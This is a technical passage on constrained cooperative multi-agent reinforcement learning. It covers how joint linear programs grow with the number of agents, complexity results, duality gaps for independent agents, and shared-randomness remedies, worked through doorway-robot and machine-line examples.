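
maximise Σ ν(s,a) (s_1 + 0.1 s_2 + … + 0.1 s_n)

subject to

(1 − γ) Σ ν(s,a) ≤ 0.8 for every agent i, summed over all pairs with s_i = 1,

the flow constraint for every joint state s,

and ν(s,a) ≥ 0. This is the earlier program with joint states and joint actions in place of single ones. There are 2^n of each, so the program has 4^n variables.

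| Agents | Variables | Flow constraints | Safety limits | Memory for ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 5 | 8 kB |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 10 | 8.4 MB |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 8.8 TB |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 30 | 9.2 million TB |

The last column allows eight bytes per variable. The program grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the safety limits barely add to its size. With 20 agents, they add only 20 rows to more than a million.

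### Storage and computation

A solver also needs the coefficients of the flow constraints. From a given joint state and action, each middle machine that chooses action 1 beside a stopped neighbour has two possible next states, and all other machines have one. The average number of possible next joint states is therefore 1.25^(n−2). Ten machines give about 6 million non-zero coefficients, which a laptop can handle. Twenty machines give 6 × 10^13, which take up almost 500 TB.

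Some of this storage is avoidable. With the Lagrange multipliers fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, and value iteration, the standard method, stores one number per joint state, which is 8 MB for 20 machines. It improves these numbers in repeated sweeps and can recalculate the transition probabilities as needed. But every sweep must go through all the joint states and actions, which takes about 17 hours at a billion terms per second. When γ is 0.99, each sweep reduces the error by only 1%, so a thousandfold reduction takes nearly 700 sweeps, or 16 months, for a single choice of multipliers. Many processors could share that work, but for 30 machines a single sweep would take about 19,000 years at the same speed.

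### Samples

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that a reduction to a single-agent problem may be valid for planning, where the model is known, but useless for learning. A learner that treats the team as one agent has to gather experience about the joint actions, which alone takes exponentially long in the worst case.

Suppose n agents act once, each choosing from A actions, and only one of the A^n joint actions earns a reward. A failed trial rules out only the joint action that was tried. If every joint action is equally likely to be the rewarded one, there is no pattern to exploit, and even the best search needs about A^n/2 trials on average. For 20 agents with two actions each, that is about 524,000 trials, or six days at one trial per second. For 30 agents, it is 17 years.

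If one joint action causes an accident instead, showing that all the others are safe by trying them takes just as long, and the search may cause the accident. However, a team that already knows one safe joint action can keep using it.

### Communication and execution

A central planner for 20 machines receives 20 bits per step and sends 20 bits back, so little data is exchanged. But the machines cannot act until the planner has received every state and every instruction has come back. If one machine's state is missing, the planner cannot tell which of two joint states the team is in.

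Training also requires communication. Xiong and Singh (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints*, argue that learning methods often assume frequent access to team rewards and other agents' actions, which is unrealistic when communication is limited. Agents that rarely communicate must reuse old data, which become unreliable as the policies change. The paper's method predicts the next several policies from the current gradient and collects data for all of them before the agents next communicate. In potential games, where a single function tracks every agent's gain from a change in its own policy, the number of communication rounds grows only as 1/ε^0.75 for a target error ε, while the number of samples grows as 1/ε^2.75. Reducing the target error tenfold therefore takes about six times as many rounds and 560 times as many samples.

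Even when communication is free, separate agents may be unable to carry out the program's answer, because it can assign any probabilities at all to the joint actions. In the line of machines, this freedom turns out to be worth nothing. Suppose each machine starts in state 1 with probability 0.8. Let machine n choose action 1 with probability 0.8 at every step and each middle machine with probability 5/6, all independently and without looking at any state. If machine i + 1 is running with probability 0.8, machine i will run at the next step with probability

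5/6 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8.

Every machine then runs exactly 80% of the time, the most the limits allow, so the policy is optimal for any number of machines. With ten machines, its total discounted reward is 0.8 × 1.9/(1 − 0.99) = 152.

A solver may return a very different policy with the same value. As in the single-agent case, the program has a solution at a corner of its feasible set. For ten machines, a corner has at most 1,034 non-zero entries, one per constraint row, while the independent policy has more than 500,000. At a corner where the team visits every joint state, the planner takes a single joint action in almost all states and mixes two or more in the few others. Agents that randomise independently can mix two joint actions only if the two differ in just one agent's action. Otherwise, the agents need a shared random draw.

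In other problems, the shared draw is essential. Suppose each robot at the doorway must also get through on at least 40% of attempts. A shared coin toss gives each of them 50%. Independent robots cannot meet this requirement, even without a safety limit. The product of their success probabilities would have to be at least 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but it equals p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16 = 0.0625. Requiring independence in the program adds quadratic equations, so the program is no longer linear.

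Independent agents can also fail when the best policy is deterministic. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a team as one agent preserves the optimal value but loses information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will pick. At the doorway, robot 1 entering alone is as good as robot 2 entering alone. If the robots follow different solutions, either both enter or neither does.

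### What complexity theory proves

Solving a finite-horizon MDP is P-complete, which means it can be done in time polynomial in the size of the input and is among the hardest problems for which this is true. A discounted CMDP can also be solved in polynomial time, because it can be written as a linear program. In both cases the input is the full table of transition probabilities, and for a team the size of this table grows exponentially with the number of agents.

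The number of possible policies is a poor measure of the problem's difficulty. A team of five machines has 32^32, or about 10^48, deterministic policies, but the linear program finds the best policy with 1,024 variables.

A team usually has a much shorter description than the full table. For 20 machines in a line, 76 probabilities specify all the transitions, because each machine's next state depends on at most its own action and one neighbour. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) studies planning from such short descriptions, for a single planner who always sees the full state. Deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with a required probability is then EXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the description. Sometimes the plan is exponentially long. If the plan may take only polynomially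 many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe still rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

Littman and colleagues show that, with a compact description, even working out how well a fixed sequence of actions performs is about as difficult as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Checking a safety limit exactly is the same kind of calculation. An approximate check is much easier, so the hard part is searching for a good policy. For example, 10,000 simulated runs will usually estimate a 5% collision risk to within half a percentage point, however many agents there are.

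These results all concern the worst case, so a particular problem can still have a simple solution. The line of machines, for example, has a compact description and, as shown above, a solution that can be stated in two sentences.

The problem becomes harder still if each agent has to act on only its own observations. The standard model for this case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which a planner writes the policies in advance. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one. Every algorithm therefore needs more than polynomial time in the worst case, and most likely doubly exponential time. For three or more agents, the result holds even if their observations together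 reveal the full state.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a square grid so that all neighbours match. Suppose the grid has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Over 40 steps, the environment randomly picks two positions, one bit at a time, and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its position without knowing the other's. The agents must name the same tile if their positions are the same, and matching tiles if their positions are adjacent. The team loses 1 for any error. The task has few states and only 40 steps, but the agents can avoid all losses only if their policies describe the same valid tiling of the whole grid, which has more than a million positions.

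This difficulty comes from policies that depend on private histories, and it arises even with two agents. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for the number of such policies. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, each agent has 2^1023 deterministic policies, compared with four for an agent that reacts only to its latest observation and in the same way at every step. Bernstein and colleagues note that when the task has no fixed end, the problem is undecidable under several common objectives.

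The team problem in the previous section avoids this kind of hardness as long as every agent sees the joint state. The hardness returns when agents see only part of the state and may use their memory. Neither the compact model nor the Dec-POMDP contains a safety constraint, but adding constraints cannot make the general problem easier, because a limit that no policy can break leaves the original problem unchanged.

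Some decentralised problems are easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) show that complexity ranges from NEXP down to P across the classes they identify, depending on whether the agents' transitions and observations are independent and whether the team is trying to reach a goal. They solve two useful classes of goal-oriented problems in polynomial time. Letting the agents communicate can improve the team's performance, but it does not change the worst-case complexity of any class in the paper.

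### Counting agents instead of listing them

The joint table records which agent is in which state. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters. Twenty agents with four state-action pairs each have 4^20 joint arrangements but only 1,771 sets of counts. For n such agents, there are (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 sets of counts, so 30 agents have 5,456.

*Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions* (2025) uses the same idea for groups of indistinguishable objects. The numbers of states and actions and the size of the resulting linear program grow polynomially with the number of objects, but exponentially with the number and size of the clusters of linked properties that the planner has to track.

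A count of the running machines is not enough to describe the line. If 10 of the 20 machines are running, the team earns 1.9 per step when machine 1 is among them and 1.0 when it isn't. Each machine also depends on one particular neighbour, so the order of the machines matters.

The infinite-population method of Mondal and colleagues, known as a mean-field approximation, replaces the counts with proportions. Its error is of the order of

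(√|S_i| + √|A_i|)/√n,

where |S_i| and |A_i| are the numbers of states and actions of one agent. A tenfold smaller error requires a hundred times as many agents, so the method works best where the joint table is largest. The number of samples grows as the inverse sixth power of the error, which corresponds to n³. The constants also matter. They grow as γ approaches 1 and as the slack in the safety limit shrinks.

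Besides interchangeable agents, the result requires rewards, costs, transitions and policies that change smoothly with the population's proportions. Slater's condition must hold, and n must be large enough. There is also a condition on how strongly the agents influence one another. Let L_P measure how much the proportions affect an agent's transitions and L_Q how much they affect its policy. The condition is

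γ (1 + 2L_P + L_Q(1 + L_P)) < 1.

At γ = 0.99, L_P must be below about 0.005 even if the policy ignores the population. This is close to requiring that the agents do not affect one another's transitions.

The approximation may still work when this condition fails. In the paper's experiment, firms decide whether to invest in product quality, which becomes harder to improve as the average quality rises. The average discounted spending per firm must stay below a limit. If the average quality moves from its lowest to its highest value, the transition probabilities of a firm with the lowest quality change almost completely, so L_P is at least 0.89. With γ = 0.9, the left-hand side of the condition is then at least 2.5. Still, the error in the predicted reward fell as the number of firms grew, and spending stayed within the limit.

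The proof also needs more support for its assumption that the best reward is a concave function of the limit. It cites Paternain and colleagues, but their averaging argument may fail for agents that randomise independently.

The limit applies only to the agents' average cost. Because the agents are identical and follow the same policy, those that start in the same state have the same expected cost. If they all start in the same state, keeping the average within the limit keeps each agent's expected cost within it too, but if they start in different states, those that start in worse states may exceed it.

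*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) applies similar ideas to a team with one global agent and many local agents, when communication is limited. The method treats the team as a game between the global agent and a single representative local agent. It improves their policies in turn, and the global agent works from a sample of the local agents. The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team policy much by changing only its own part, though the team policy may still be far from the best one.

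### Fewer samples for a weaker goal

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) uses the term "curse of multiagency" for the explosion in the number of samples needed as the joint action space grows. Several recent algorithms avoid it, but they search for an equilibrium rather than the best team policy.

For teams with one common reward, Xiong and Singh reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with a number of samples that depends on the size of the largest individual action set, not on the product of all the set sizes. This is consistent with the search argument above, because an equilibrium can be much easier to find than the best joint action. Suppose there are 20 agents with two actions each, and only one joint action is rewarded. Any joint action that differs from the rewarded one for at least two agents is an equilibrium, because no agent can reach the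 reward by changing only its own action. There are 1,048,555 such equilibria, all with zero reward, and an algorithm can find one of them immediately.

For some equilibria, the number of samples needed can grow with the number of agents. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) proves that finding a deterministic equilibrium in a cooperative game can take a number of samples proportional to the sum of the agents' action counts. For 20 agents with two actions each, this sum is 40, while the number of joint actions is about a million.

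When agents have different rewards, finding a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many samples, as Gai and Shi note. Many algorithms therefore aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may follow a shared random plan and none can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it while the others follow it. For games with a single decision, *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) gives an error bound of √(n³ Σ_i |A_i|/T) after T trials, up to logarithmic factors, so the number of trials needed for a given error is polynomial in the number of agents.

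For games with many steps, the algorithm in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) needs about S²H⁶ max_i |A_i|/ε² samples, where S is the number of states and H the number of steps. Its guarantee covers only deviations by agents without memory. In the paper's rock-paper-scissors example, the plan picks a random throw for each player at the start and repeats it in every round. A player without memory cannot exploit this, but one who remembers the opponent's first throw can win every later round.

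Gai and Shi extend the approach to robust games, in which the transition probabilities may differ from the estimated ones within set limits. Their method also reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Their sample bound depends on the number of features that describe a state and an agent's own action, so it can apply even with infinitely many states.

However, S in the bound of *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* counts joint states. For 20 machines, S is 2^20 and S² is 4^20, the same as the number of variables in the linear program. The algorithm removes the exponential growth in joint actions but not in joint states. The features used by Gai and Shi help only if a few of them describe the joint state well enough. Agents may also need a shared random draw during execution to follow a coarse correlated equilibrium.

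## Independent choices and the failure of Lagrange multipliers

A central planner can give the joint actions any probabilities, but agents that draw their actions separately can only produce product policies. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that under this restriction the Lagrangian method can have a positive duality gap, meaning that the lowest upper bound from the Lagrangian dual problem can be higher than the reward of every safe product policy. The conference also lists the paper as *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

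Their limits apply to the team's average safety scores. A limit for each agent is the special case in which each score measures only one agent's risk.

### Independence as an equation

Let a_{−i} stand for the actions of every agent except i. Under a product policy, agent i's action is independent of the others' actions in each joint state:

π(a|s) = π^i(a_i|s) × π^{−i}(a_{−i}|s).

To express this in terms of visits, let ν(s) be the total visits to joint state s, so that ν(s,a) = ν(s) π(a|s). Multiplying both sides by ν(s)² gives

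ν(s,a) ν(s) = ν(s,a_i) ν(s,a_{−i}),

where ν(s,a_i) counts the visits to s in which agent i takes action a_i, and ν(s,a_{−i}) counts those in which the others take a_{−i}. Both are sums of entries of the joint table, so each side is quadratic in ν. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse. If an occupancy measure satisfies this equation for every state, joint action and agent, it belongs to a product policy. The reason is that an agent independent of all the rest can be split off, then the next one, and so on until every agent stands alone.

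For the two robots at the doorway, the equation reduces to

ν(enter, enter) ν(wait, wait) = ν(enter, wait) ν(wait, enter).

The earlier table for p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 passes this test, since both sides equal 0.05 × 0.45. The policy in which robot 1 always enters and robot 2 always waits also passes, as does the reverse policy, because both sides are zero in each case. But the average of these two policies fails, because it puts ½ in each of the two cells on the right side of the equation and zero in the cells on the left. The set of occupancy measures that independent agents can produce is therefore not convex, so the single-agent proof of a zero gap, which relied on averaging occupancy measures, does not apply.

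### Limits alone and agents alone

Chen and colleagues rewrite the team problem as the linear program from the previous section with the product condition added. They then compare it with two simpler problems.

With a single agent, the problem with safety limits has no product condition, so it remains a linear program. A team without safety limits can ignore the quadratic equations because it always has an optimal deterministic policy, so its agents lose nothing by acting independently. Both problems can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the joint table.

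Neither shortcut works when there are both limits and several agents, because the limits may make every optimal joint policy a mixture, and the product condition may rule out all of those mixtures.

### An entry limit at the doorway

The simplest example of the gap replaces the collision limit at the doorway with a limit on entries. Each robot may enter on at most half of its attempts, perhaps because entering drains its battery. The objective is the sum of the two success probabilities, which is twice the average used earlier.

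The shared coin from the earlier doorway example meets both limits and gives a total of 1.

Without the coin, the total is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq = ½ − ½(1 − 2p)(1 − 2q).

The limits require p ≤ ½ and q ≤ ½, so neither bracket can be negative and the total cannot exceed ½. The total equals ½ whenever one robot enters exactly half of the time, whatever the other does within its limit. For example, robot 1 can toss its own coin to decide whether to enter while robot 2 always waits.

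Now put a price on each limit. The Lagrangian is

L = p + q − 2pq + μ_1(½ − p) + μ_2(½ − q).

For fixed prices, L is linear in p and linear in q, so one of the four deterministic policies maximises it.

| Policy | Total success | Score at prices μ_1 and μ_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | ½(μ_1 + μ_2) |
| Only robot 1 enters | 1 | 1 − ½(μ_1 − μ_2) |
| Only robot 2 enters | 1 | 1 + ½(μ_1 − μ_2) |
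| Both enter | 0 | −½(μ_1 + μ_2) |

The second and third scores average 1 whatever the multipliers are, so the highest score is never below 1. It equals 1 when the multipliers are equal and at most 1. The dual optimum is therefore 1, while the best safe product policy achieves a total of ½, so the duality gap is ½.

### What the gap measures

In the doorway example, the duality gap equals the reward that a shared coin would add, and the proof by Chen and colleagues implies that this is always so. When the multipliers are fixed, the team has an ordinary problem without constraints. Some deterministic policy is then optimal, so letting the agents coordinate their random choices does not change the optimal value. With coordination, the team is a single agent, whose gap is zero. The lowest bound over all multipliers is therefore the best safe reward with coordination, and the gap is the amount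 by which it exceeds the best safe reward without coordination.

The gap is therefore positive if and only if no optimal joint policy is a product policy. In the line of machines from the previous section, independent choices achieve the best joint value, so the gap is zero and the multipliers give the right bound. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, independently found that strong duality, meaning a zero gap, can fail in a broader class of problems that includes teams with a common reward. They also point out that Lagrangian methods had worked well in earlier experiments on such teams, though without guarantees. Both findings are consistent with the condition above, since some teams have a gap and others do not.

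The example that Chen and colleagues use for their proof has two agents, one state and two actions, 0 and 1. The team earns 1 per step when the actions match. A first safety score is 1 when both agents choose 0, and a second is 1 when both choose 1. The discount factor is ½, and the discounted total of each safety score must reach 1/8. If the agents choose action 0 with probabilities p and q, the problem is

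maximise 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)
subject to 2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8.

The best product policies are p = q = ¼ and p = q = ¾, which each earn 5/4. The lowest upper bound is 2, reached when the Lagrange multipliers are zero, so the gap is ¾. The agents can achieve 2 if they share a coin flip, both choosing 0 half of the time and both choosing 1 the other half.

However, this gap disappears if the agents can keep count of the steps. Suppose both choose 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step. They match every time and earn 2. The first safety score totals 1, and the second totals ½ + ¼ + … = 1, so both are well above 1/8. The agents act deterministically, so they need no coin. Remembering the past can therefore help a team, though it doesn't help a single agent with discounted limits. The decision at the doorway happens only once, so the agents can't use such a schedule there,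 and that gap remains.

### Running the primal-dual method by hand

In the doorway example, both multipliers start at zero and the step size is 0.1. At each update, the team chooses the best policy for the current multipliers, and then each multiplier changes in proportion to its robot's constraint violation. The team breaks the initial tie by choosing "Robot 1 alone".

| Update | μ_1 | μ_2 | Best policy | Robot 1's entry rate | Robot 2's entry rate |
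|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Robot 1 alone | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | Robot 2 alone | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | Robot 1 alone | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | Robot 2 alone | 0 | 1 |

The first update raises robot 1's multiplier to 0.05 because robot 1 exceeded its limit by ½. Robot 2 is under its limit, but its multiplier stays at zero because it cannot be negative. "Robot 2 alone" now scores 1.025 and "robot 1 alone" scores 0.975, so the robots swap roles. The next update swaps the multipliers too, and the cycle repeats forever. Whatever the step size, every policy in the cycle breaks one robot's limit by ½.

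A single agent's primal-dual method can oscillate in the same way, as it did in the two-route example, where choosing one of the stored policies at random solved the problem on average. The doorway run also has a perfect average, with each robot entering half of the time and a total of 1. But the robots achieve this average only if both pick the same stored policy. If each robot picks separately, their entries are independent and the total falls to ½.

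So the method solves the version of the problem in which the agents share a coin. This is true in general if the team finds an exactly optimal deterministic policy at each update, because those updates are also a valid run of the method for a central planner. The method fails when agents that cannot share a random draw have to carry out the averaged solution.

Chen and colleagues prove bounds on the method's errors after T updates for teams with a duality gap Δ. The method outputs a policy picked at random from the run. Its expected reward falls short of that of the best safe product policy by at most an amount of order 1/√T. Its expected violation, with each limit weighted by the largest Lagrange multiplier the algorithm allows, is at most a term of order 1/√T plus 2Δ, and the 2Δ does not shrink with more training. They estimate that the method needs about 1/ε⁵ samples, up to a logarithmic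 factor, to bring the errors other than 2Δ down to ε.

But their own example contradicts the violation bound. The policy p = q = ½ has a slack ξ of 3/8 on both limits, and the theorem then sets the largest price to

(2/ξ) × (1/(1 − γ) + Δ) = (2/0.375) × (2 + 0.75) ≈ 14.7.

In the example, a run with exact updates alternates between both agents choosing 0 and both choosing 1. Each of these policies misses one safety threshold by 1/8, so the weighted violation is 14.7/8 ≈ 1.83 at every update. The theorem's bound falls towards 2Δ = 1.5 as T grows, so the violation eventually exceeds it. The error is in a step of the proof that needs one fixed set of weights for the whole run but uses weights that depend on which limits are broken at each update. The step is valid if we average the safety scores over the run before measuring the violation. The shared-coin argument then shows that the violation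 goes to zero with exact updates, even without the 2Δ term. The warning that every single policy from the run may be unsafe, however long the training, remains true.

Weaker guarantees are still possible when the duality gap is positive. Ying and colleagues aim for a first-order stationary point, and the entry-limited doorway has one at p = q = ½ with both multipliers at zero. This point is safe and gives a total reward of ½, the most that independent robots can achieve within their limits. But it is a saddle point, because the total rises if robot 1 enters slightly more often and robot 2 less often by the same amount, and robot 1 then breaks its limit.

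### Learning without prices

As an alternative, Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm with no multipliers, based on a single-agent method from 2021 called CRPO. At each update, the agents check the safety scores in random order. If one is below its threshold by more than a set tolerance, they all work to raise that score. Otherwise they work to raise the reward. Agent i then changes its policy by

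new π^i(a_i|s) ∝ π^i(a_i|s) exp(α Q_i(s,a_i)),

where α is a step size and Q_i is the expected discounted total of the chosen score or reward if agent i takes a_i now and everyone otherwise follows the current policies. Each agent changes only its own probabilities, so the result is always a product policy. The final output is a random choice among the policies that passed the safety check.

This algorithm has a different obstacle, in how the agents estimate advantages. The advantage of an action is its expected total minus that of the current policy. Each agent estimates the advantage of its own action while averaging over what the others do, so the agents' updates are jointly correct only if their separate advantages add up to the advantage of the joint action. Chen and colleagues call the largest discrepancy between that sum and the joint advantage the advantage gap, ζ. It is zero exactly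 when the joint Q-function is a sum of terms that each depend on only one agent's action.

In the matching example, suppose both agents currently always choose 0. Switching only one agent to 1 lowers the team's reward by 1, so the two separate advantages add up to −2. Switching both leaves the reward unchanged because their actions still match, so the joint advantage is 0 and the advantage gap for the reward is 2.

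After T updates by n agents, the shortfall in reward and the violation of each limit are at most of the order of

√(n / (T(1 − γ)⁵)) + ζ/(1 − γ)²,

where each bound uses the advantage gaps for the reward or for the safety scores. The number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, apart from the fixed error due to ζ. That fixed error can make the guarantee empty. In the matching example, the proof's bound on the lost reward includes the term 2ζ/(1 − γ)² = 16, although no policy can earn more than 2.

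Nevertheless, the algorithm works well on that example. Chen and colleagues prove this separately, for step sizes up to 0.001 and starting policies fairly close to the optimum p = q = ¼. They prove that with a step size of 0.001, every policy after about 51,000 updates is safe and has both probabilities within 0.014 of ¼. In their simulations, the policies became safe after about 2,500 updates. The algorithm also needs a safety margin here, so it treats a limit as broken until the score exceeds the threshold by 0.006. The primal-dual method never produces a safe policy on the same problem.

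A second example gives the opposite result. The team now earns 1 only when both agents choose 0. The single safety score is 1 whenever the actions match, and its discounted total must reach 1.8 out of a possible 2. The best policy is for both agents to choose 0. Because this policy is deterministic, there is no gap, and the primal-dual method finds this policy at the first update.

The algorithm without Lagrange multipliers can fail on this problem. Suppose the agents start with p + q = 1, for instance p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. The safety score is too low, so each agent tries to match the other. This moves p and q towards each other by equal amounts, so p + q stays equal to 1. The safety score is then 4p(1 − p), which is never more than 1, so the agents approach p = q = ½ and never become safe.

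This deadlock occurs only if the agents start exactly balanced, and random errors in the estimates would upset that balance. But if p + q falls slightly below 1, the agents drift towards both choosing 1, which is safe but earns almost no reward. Any gradual move from there to both choosing 0 would take them through unsafe policies.

### How hard the best product policy is to find

A duality gap rules out one solution method, but it does not make a problem computationally hard. Chen and colleagues make a weaker claim about computational difficulty than the word "hardness" suggests. They observe that problems with linear and quadratic equations have "no known polynomial-time algorithm", and report the view that the general problem is probably NP-complete. Neither point proves that the team problem is hard, because the product condition produces only a special kind of quadratic equation.

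A short reduction from the maximum cut problem proves NP-hardness when agents can have many limits. Maximum cut is the NP-hard problem of dividing the m vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

Two agents each choose one action, without communicating. The available actions are the m vertices of a graph and one spare action. Each agent may choose any vertex with probability at most 1/m. If both agents choose the same vertex, the team receives a reward equal to the number of edges at that vertex. If they choose two vertices joined by an edge, the reward is −1. For all other choices, the reward is 0.

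Suppose both agents choose each vertex of some group with probability 1/m and use the spare action the rest of the time. Their expected reward is 1/m² times the number of edges that leave the group. Edges inside the group cancel because each one adds 1 for each of its ends and subtracts 1 for each order in which the agents can choose the two ends.

No other pair of independent policies earns more than the best such group. The table of rewards is a positive semidefinite matrix, so two agents with different policies earn no more than the average of what they would earn if both used the first policy or both used the second. When both use the same policy, the reward is a convex function of the vertex probabilities, so some optimal policy gives each vertex probability 0 or 1/m. An algorithm that finds the best safe product policy would therefore also find the maximum cut.

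The joint table has only (m + 1)² entries, and a linear program solves the same problem quickly if the agents may share a random draw, so the difficulty here comes from requiring the agents to choose independently, not from the number of agents. If the required reward is treated as one more limit, the construction also shows that deciding whether any safe product policy exists is NP-hard.

Ying and colleagues state that finding the best policy in their formulation is NP-hard in general. Their formulation allows an agent to have several safety margins, so the construction supports this claim even for linear objectives, provided that the agents' next states record the rewards. The construction does not cover teams in which every agent has a single linear limit.

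### Giving the team a shared coin

The direct remedy is to let the agents share randomness. With one safety limit for each of n agents, the single-agent result on mixtures applies to the whole team, so the best joint policy is a random choice among at most n + 1 deterministic team policies, drawn once at the start. For 20 agents, this is a choice among at most 21 policies, which takes less than five bits per run. If the agents start with the same list of random numbers, they can make the draw without communicating during operation. They must all use the same entry, however, because if one doorway robot skips an entry, both robots may enter.

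Agents that can see one another can also generate a shared coin flip while acting. Suppose each robot first turns on a light with probability ½, then robot 1 enters if the lights match and robot 2 enters if they differ. Each robot enters half of the time, and they never collide. The robots still act independently at every step, but the lights are part of the joint state, so both robots can respond to them. The extra step delays the reward, so the discounted total is γ instead of 1.

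Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, studied teams in which each agent sees some common observations and some of its own. They compared two ways to coordinate. In one, the team randomly draws a complete set of individual policies before the start. In the other, a coordinator who sees only the common observations randomly chooses, at each step, a rule that tells every agent how to respond to its private information. They proved that both produce the same occupancy measures when the number of possible observations is finite, so a single shared draw at the start is as good as a coordinator who randomises throughout the run.

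Khan and Subramanian also state that strong duality in general requires joint randomisation. This conflicts with their earlier paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023), which claims to prove strong duality for agents that randomise "without any common randomness". The entry-limited doorway meets the assumptions of that theorem but has a duality gap of ½, so the theorem cannot hold as stated.

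The problem is how Khan and Subramanian's proof averages policies. It uses a minimax theorem, which requires a convex set of policies and, when the team minimises cost, a Lagrangian that is convex on that set. There are two ways to average "robot 1 alone" and "robot 2 alone", and neither meets both requirements. Choosing between them with a shared coin keeps the Lagrangian linear, but the resulting policy is no longer independent. Averaging each robot's probabilities separately gives an independent policy, p = q = ½, but its total success is ½ instead of 1, so the Lagrangian is not convex. If the team can use any joint mixture of individual policies, the set is convex, the Lagrangian is linear and the argument works.

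### Settling for an equilibrium

When agents can't share a coin flip to coordinate their choices, the best product policy may be too hard to find. Alatur and colleagues therefore look for a generalised Nash equilibrium, a safe team policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part while keeping the team safe. It is called "generalised" because what one agent may do depends on the others' policies.

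In a constrained Markov potential game, the agents may have different rewards, but whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single potential function changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected reward. If all agents share one reward, the potential is the team's expected total reward. The agents also share one or more safety limits that depend on everyone's behaviour. The safe product policy with the highest potential is always an equilibrium, but there may be many worse equilibria.

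The algorithm makes agents take turns:

1. The team starts from a safe policy.
2. Each agent works out its best safe reply while the others keep their policies fixed.
3. The team adopts the reply that gives the largest improvement and discards the rest.
4. The process stops when no agent can gain more than ε/2, where ε is the target error.

When the other agents' policies are fixed, they are part of the environment, so an agent can find its best reply by solving an ordinary single-agent CMDP. That problem has zero duality gap, so Lagrange multipliers can be used again. The team stays safe if only one agent adopts its best reply at a time. For example, if both doorway robots start by waiting, each one's best reply is to enter every time, and they would collide if both adopted it at once.

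Every adopted reply raises the potential by more than ε/2, so the process must end. Alatur and colleagues show that 2nH/ε rounds are enough for n agents over H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. With a common reward, the potential cannot exceed H, so 2H/ε rounds are enough. For 20 agents, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the process then takes at most 200 rounds, each with 20 single-agent problems.

The equilibrium can still be poor. If both robots start by entering with probability 0.2 under the earlier collision limit of 0.05, robot 1's best safe reply is to raise its probability to 0.25, which brings the collision risk to exactly 0.05. Neither robot can then enter more often without breaking the limit, and neither gains by entering less often. The total success probability is 0.35. If both robots started by waiting, robot 1 would switch to always entering while robot 2 kept waiting, for a total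 of 1.

Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm on two agents crossing a four-by-four grid to a goal, with an allowed collision cost of 0.1. Under the resulting policy, one agent usually took a different route, and the two collided with probability 0.1. Solving the dual problem directly could return a policy under which they always collided. In a second test, eight agents chose among four options whose rewards depended on how many agents picked the same one. On average over repeated runs, the agents in both tests reached an equilibrium with a cost close to the limit.

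When the agents have to learn the transition probabilities, the number of samples depends on how they can explore. Alatur and colleagues give bounds for problems with a single limit, because the single-agent solvers they use handle only one. If the agents can query a simulator at any state and joint action, the main term is of the order of

n |S| H⁸ Σ_i |A_i| / (ε³ ξ²),

where |S| is the number of joint states, |A_i| is the number of actions of agent i, and ξ is a guaranteed slack. If they have to learn by acting and remain safe throughout, it becomes

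n |S|² H¹⁰ Σ_i |A_i| / (ε⁵ c²),

where c is at most ξ and measures the slack of the safe policies available during learning. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about a thousand times as many samples with a simulator and a hundred thousand times as many without one. Like the equilibrium algorithms in the previous section, this one avoids the product of the agents' action counts but still depends on the number of joint states.

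Requiring slack ξ is also demanding, because each agent must be able to satisfy the limit on its own, with room to spare, whatever the others do. The requirement is met for collisions at the doorway, since either robot can prevent them by waiting, but not for the entry limits, because robot 1 cannot stop robot 2 from entering too often.

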